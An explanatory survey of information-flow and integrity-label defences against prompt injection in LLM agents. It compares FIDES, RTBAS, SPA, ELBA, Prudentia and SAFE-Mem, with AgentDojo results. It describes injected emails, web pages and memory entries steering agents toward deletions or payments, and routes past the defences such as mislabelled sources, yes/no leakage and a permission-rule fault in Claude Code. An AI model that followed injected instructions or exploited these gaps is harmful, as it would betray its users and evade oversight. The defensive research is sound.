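Integrity labels can protect an agent even after a prompt injection has caused its model to request a dangerous tool call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES on this principle in 2025, and several groups have since built similar systems. In tests, the labels blocked nearly every attack, but they also blocked much of the work users had asked for.

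### What FIDES labels

FIDES attaches a secrecy label and an integrity label to every message, tool call, call argument and tool result. The developer's instructions and the user's request start with public secrecy and High integrity. A tool's result can carry one label or a separate label for each field, so an email's date might be High integrity while its subject and body are Low.

The context label is the join of the labels in the context, since Costa and colleagues put untrusted data at the top. Before each tool call, the software checks one or both of two policies:

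- *Trusted action.* The context that produced the call must be High.
- *Permitted flow.* Everyone who will receive the data must be allowed to read it.

In the tests, deleting a file or sending money required a trusted action. Sending an email had to satisfy at least one of the two policies, and adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both. An agent with a Low context could therefore send an email if the recipients were allowed to read the contents. The designers also banned untrusted links in these emails, because a link can carry data out.

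FIDES hides untrusted text from the model so that the agent can keep its authority after fetching an email. If a field in a tool's result would lower the context label, the software stores the field in a *variable* and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it calls that tool. For example, if Dick asks his agent to forward his three latest emails to Tom, the model can arrange this without reading them.

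To summarise the emails, FIDES uses a *quarantined model*, a second language model with no tools. FIDES stores the model's answer in a new variable, which is Low if the emails were Low. Harry's email can still spoil the summary, for example with an instruction to return nothing, but it can't make the quarantined model delete a file.

Sometimes the main model needs to know what a variable contains to choose its next step. It can inspect the variable, but this puts the contents into its context and lowers the context's label. To limit its exposure, it can first ask the quarantined model for a *typed* answer, such as yes or no, or one option from a list. The software prevents the quarantined model from producing anything else. The answer's label records its type, so a designer can write a policy that lets a Low yes-or-no answer influence an action but doesn't let Low text do so.

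### One email task, step by step

Suppose Harry has emailed Dick to propose a meeting. Dick asks his agent to check his three latest emails and add any proposed meeting to his calendar. Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES can do this:

| Step | Integrity of the new data | Context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dick makes his request. | High | High |
| 2. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores them in variable A. | Low, text | High |
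| 3. The quarantined model reads A and answers whether it proposes a meeting. The answer goes into B. | Low, yes/no | High |
| 4. The main model inspects B. | none | Low, yes/no |
| 5. The quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants from A into C. | Low, text | Low, yes/no |
| 6. The main model asks for a calendar event with the details in C. | none | Low, yes/no |

A plain trusted-action rule would refuse step 6, because the context is no longer High. To allow it, the designer has to write a policy that accepts a context if Low data has influenced it only through yes-or-no answers. The policy must also accept Low arguments, since the details in C come from Harry. If the main model had read the email directly, its context would contain Low text and the same policy would refuse the call.

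Harry can still decide whether the event appears and what it contains. His words never reach the main model, so he can't turn the task into a deletion. A yes-or-no answer gives him one bit of influence over the model's plan.

However, the label can't show how many such answers the main model has read. In any lattice, joining a label with itself gives the same label, so a context with twenty yes-or-no answers has the same label as a context with one. Twenty answers can distinguish more than a million cases. The danger is limited because the main model chooses the questions and Harry controls only the answers, but a careful policy would also cap the number of answers.

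### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. The version Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Testers pair each task with each goal from the same environment, plant the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read, and check whether the agent carries them out. Costa and colleagues chose an attack that names the tools the agent should call, because it was the most effective against GPT-4o, the model they mainly tested.

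Without any defence, the GPT-4o agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES with its policy checks switched off carried out 21, because the main model could inspect Low variables and follow instructions in them. With the checks on, no injection succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. The checks therefore provide the security, while the variables and the quarantined model help the agent do useful work despite the checks.

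The count of zero depends partly on judgement. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES. Costa and colleagues reviewed the recorded successes for all the agents by hand and excluded calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that only changed what the agent told the user, such as praise for a particular hotel.

The table below shows how many user tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it, averaged across the four environments. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model.

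| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES with checks | 50% | 61% |

The checks roughly halved the share of tasks that the ordinary agent completed. FIDES recovered 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, which handled variables better. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or fetched Low data that it did not need.

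Many of the remaining failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the agent has to read some data before it can determine which actions to take, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, a system whose planner writes a complete program before it reads any data, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. They report no successful injections of the kind CaMeL was built to stop.

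### Three other designs

Once a label has fallen, it can block calls that the Low data did not influence, a problem known in information-flow research as *label creep*. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce it by working out a new label for each step. The software divides the conversation into labelled regions. Before the model acts, a *screener* picks the regions that the next step needs, and the step gets their combined label. The software then hides every region whose label is more restrictive than the step's.

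Suppose the conversation contains Dick's request and one of Harry's emails. If the screener classifies the email as unnecessary for the next call, the software hides it from the model and the call can be High. Otherwise, the model receives the email and the label falls. Harry may try to mislead the screener, since it reads his text. A wrong choice can make the agent fail at its task or bother the user, but it cannot let Low text produce a High call.

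One version of the screener is another language model, and the other is a small neural network that uses a model's internal attention scores to estimate which regions influenced that model's output. Both were expensive, and on the banking tasks the language-model screener roughly doubled cost and running time.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on 629 pairs of tasks and attacks, and it stopped every attack that violated their policy. When there was no attack, the agent completed 10 percentage points fewer tasks with the language-model screener than with no defence, and 7.4 points fewer with the attention screener. Under attack, the losses were about 1 and 3 points, respectively, probably because injections also distract an undefended agent from its task. In Slack, where tasks often involve acting on untrusted web pages, completion without an attack fell to 22% and 33%, respectively.

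In SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, a planner writes a complete plan, and a checker examines its labels before any tool runs. Each tool's policy sets the lowest integrity the tool accepts and the highest integrity its results can have. The checker follows every value from step to step. It also lowers the label of everything inside a branch whose condition depends on Low data, which catches the implicit flows that Denning described. If the calendar tool required High input, SPA would reject Dick's meeting task without opening an email, because the decision to create the event depends on the emails, and the email tool's policy marks its results as Low.

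In SPA, the quarantined model's answers keep the integrity level of their inputs, even when the answer is only yes or no. If the plan fails the check, the query ends and the planner can't try again. This stops an attacker from using repeated rejections to steer the planner, but it also stops the planner from correcting a harmless mistake.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, four of 949 attacks succeeded against SPA without label checks and none succeeded with them, but the checks reduced task completion from 53% to 29%. Few attacks were left for the checks to stop because fixing the plan in advance had already blocked nearly all of them. The benchmark may understate the labels' value, though, because its attacks are mostly instructions rather than false values such as an altered account number.

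In Language-Based Agent Control, Zhou and colleagues let an agent act by writing programs in Haskell, where a program's type restricts what it may do. Their implementation, ELBA, uses an existing Haskell library that keeps a current label for each running program. The label falls when the program reads Low data, as under Biba's low-water mark.

An agent can keep its own label High by starting a subagent to read the Low data. The subagent's label falls, and it returns a sealed result that the parent can pass on without opening. FIDES's quarantined model works similarly but has no tools, while an ELBA subagent may still use any tool that accepts its lowered label.

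| System | What carries a label | When integrity falls | How work can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | messages, calls, arguments, results and variables | when the main model reads Low data | a policy can accept typed answers |
| RTBAS | regions of the conversation | for any step that needs a Low region | the user can approve the call |
| SPA | every value in a plan and every stored result | when a value or a branch depends on Low data | it can't, unless the user makes a new request |
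| ELBA | running programs and the data they read | when a program reads Low data | the parent leaves the reading to a subagent |

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. With its policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

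### When an email has to lead to an action

These losses come mainly from tasks like Dick's meeting request. That task can't be distinguished from Harry's attack by integrity labels alone, because in both cases Low text leads to a change in Dick's calendar, and the labels don't record what Dick wanted.

The simplest response is to refuse both, as SPA does. Its label check ended about 53% of the AgentDojo runs. Refusing may be right for payments, but it seems excessive for a calendar entry that Dick can delete in a second.

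Typed endorsement lets the agent continue if the developer has foreseen the possible answers. For example, an agent that sorts messages can let the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. But the type only guarantees that the answer has the right form. A "yes" based on Low data may still be false, so the guarantee is weaker than the one Clark and Wilson required. Typed answers also don't help with a free-text to-do list, because nobody can list in advance every task it might contain.

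The third response is to ask the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this changes how the drawbacks of labels should be measured. Many agents in use already ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas a system with labels needs to ask only when a call fails the policy check. Earlier tests compared labelled agents that never asked for approval with unprotected agents that acted as if someone had approved everything.

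Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES. It tells the model about the labels and policies, so that the model can plan to avoid violations, and makes it explain why it needs to open a variable. They counted the approvals that each agent would have needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the results were:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
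|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 48 | 24% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the data, so that the user doesn't have to approve each call. Suppose Tom emails Dick a list of ten jobs for the agent. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context falls to Low and Dick has to approve ten calls. If Dick endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten jobs without asking him again.

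But one endorsement also covers everything else in the email. If Harry has slipped an eleventh job into the list and Dick misses it, the agent will treat that job as High too. With separate approvals, Dick would see the eleventh call by itself, although he may have stopped reading the prompts by then. Endorsement therefore suits a short text that Dick can check in full.

Kolluri and colleagues left out the corresponding option for secrets, a general permission to disclose a document, because whether disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. Endorsement depends on the situation too. Dick may be happy for an email to determine what goes into his calendar but not where his money goes, so an endorsement would be safer if it specified the actions it covers.

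No users took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call needed for a task and stop every call caused by an injection. Harry can't prevent the software from asking Dick for approval, because the labels determine when it asks, but he may be able to influence the text Dick sees in the prompt. Designing approval prompts that resist this remains future work.

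An agent doesn't need approval when its task doesn't depend on untrusted text. Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a test in which agents use simulated copies of the websites GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia blocked every attack. It needed no approvals because the only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

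### Who sets the first label?

Every guarantee so far assumes that the data started with the right label. Costa and colleagues took their secrecy labels from the tasks. For example, an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients. They marked a field as Low integrity if any AgentDojo injection used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but outside a benchmark nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will use.

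Zhong and colleagues set their labels from what each application does, without looking at individual test cases, which is closer to what a developer would have to do. This led to a failure in one workspace case, where the injection was in text that counted as written by the user. That text was labeled High, so RTBAS didn't track it.

A developer could label the parts of an email or web page separately. An email's subject and body are free text that anyone can write. The sender's address is more reliable if the mail server has authenticated it, though authentication proves only who sent the message. In the WASP test, posts and issue descriptions on web pages were labeled Low, while the site's own buttons and text boxes were labeled High.

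The systems differ in how they treat missing labels. RTBAS treats an unlabelled region as public and trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES also treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. SPA rejects a plan that uses an unlabelled stored result. Trusting unlabelled data by default keeps an agent working when a developer adds a new tool and forgets to label its output, but it also lets an attacker use that output to influence the agent without any policy check detecting it.

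The cautious default for unlabelled data would be secret and Low integrity, the top of the combined lattice, from which data may flow almost nowhere. An agent with this default would be nearly useless until somebody had labelled all its sources. A reasonable compromise is to treat unlabelled data as Low integrity and let the developer set its secrecy separately.

Tools can also lose labels. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that sends private data in a message and then reads it back through a tool that marks sent messages as public. The same can happen with integrity labels. If the agent saves Harry's text in Dick's notes, and the notes tool marks everything it returns as High, the text becomes High without anyone checking it. To prevent this, the notes program has to store the label with the text, and most existing programs have no place to store it.

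Costa and colleagues mention that a system can raise a document's initial label automatically by running the document through an injection detector and marking it as trusted if it passes, but they warn against relying on this too much. An attacker who can fool the detector gets text marked as High, so the labels protect the agent only as well as the detector does.

### Labels on stored memory

An agent's memory can carry Low text into a later conversation. SPA stores each result with its label and a short description that the planner wrote before any tool ran. A later planner receives the description but not the value. SPA retrieves the value only while the new plan is running, and the value keeps its original label.

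To test this, Girrens and Wang split the 97 AgentDojo tasks into series of two to five requests. With label checks on, the attack success rate was 0.2%, including two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. Task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The test is weak evidence about delayed attacks, because AgentDojo's injections were designed to work immediately. Even when later planners could read the stored values and no labels applied, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded.

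Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, aimed at a subtler problem. A web page may state that Dick has approved a certain supplier. The agent can store this as a report of what the page says, but weeks later it may treat the approval as Dick's own. SAFE-Mem therefore ranks stored statements by how much they can bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission.

Each statement has a *kind*, which is what it appears to be, and an *authority*, which is the highest kind that its source may establish. Its effective level is the lower of the two. For example, "Dick has approved this supplier" on a web page looks like a permission, but a web page has authority only for descriptions. The agent may use the statement to answer a question about what the page said, but not as permission to buy from the supplier. A statement derived from several sources takes the lowest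 authority among them.

Only the user can raise a statement's authority, by explicitly asking the agent to remember it. The statement's authority can rise no higher than the kind the user asked for. If the user says "keep the settings in this document", only the document's settings gain authority.

In 2,999 attacks on stored memory, SAFE-Mem reduced the success rate from 26.7% to 2.6% with GPT-5.6-terra and from 10.9% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 5.5. A rival defence that withheld far more did slightly better with Haiku, at 0.5%, but its agent could answer only 2.4% of the questions about what the user had asked it to remember, compared with 84.3% for SAFE-Mem's agent. Some attacks may still succeed partly because a language model decides what kind of statement it is storing and what kind a request calls for, and either decision can be wrong.

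### How far do the tests reach?

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the method that had made earlier defences look strong. The warning applies less to the policy check itself, because comparing two labels gives the same result whatever Harry writes, while a detector has to recognise wording that he can keep changing.

An attacker who knew the system might plant text in a source that a developer had wrongly marked High, use an action that the policy allows in a Low context, or word an email so that Dick endorses it. AgentDojo tests little of this, especially when the people who write the policies and labels already know its attacks.

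Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which restricts tool calls with privilege rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind did no better, at 2.6%. The result is encouraging, but the test used one handmade attack on a small model, and Progent doesn't use integrity labels.

The standard attacks have also become too easy to resist. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four models resisted all 105 of AgentDojo's Slack injections without any policies, so that test shows agents losing many tasks to labels with no gain in security. To test what happens when an injection gets through, Zhou and colleagues removed the subagent's real task whenever it read an injection, leaving the attacker's text as its only instructions. Between 16 and 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model,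 and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with them. Under attack, the agents completed 40 to 48% of their tasks with policies and 67 to 76% without.

This is the best evidence for labels on recent models, because it doesn't depend on how clever the attack is. It still assumes correct labels, and it covers only one environment. Most of the FIDES and RTBAS figures come from GPT-4o, which is several generations old. The o1 model lost fewer tasks to mishandled variables, and better models should too, but they can't complete tasks that a policy forbids.

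Late in 2026, some researchers were trying to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs influenced a call. *Sightline* (2026), published in November, removes the labels of inputs it judges irrelevant. In its test, a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. However, the method dropped the Low label from a small share of the links between an attack call and the injected text behind it. A method that estimates influence can therefore drop a label that mattered, which a simple join never does.

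There is little evidence about integrity labels in commercial agents. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed form of FIDES but give no results from its use. The products in the other papers rely on different controls. According to Kolluri and colleagues, GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor reads without asking for approval but requires it for other tool calls. Zhou and colleagues write that Claude Code combines an operating-system sandbox with permission rules that match the text of commands. In March 2026, a fault in those rules let some forbidden commands through because the software checked only the first of several commands joined on one line.
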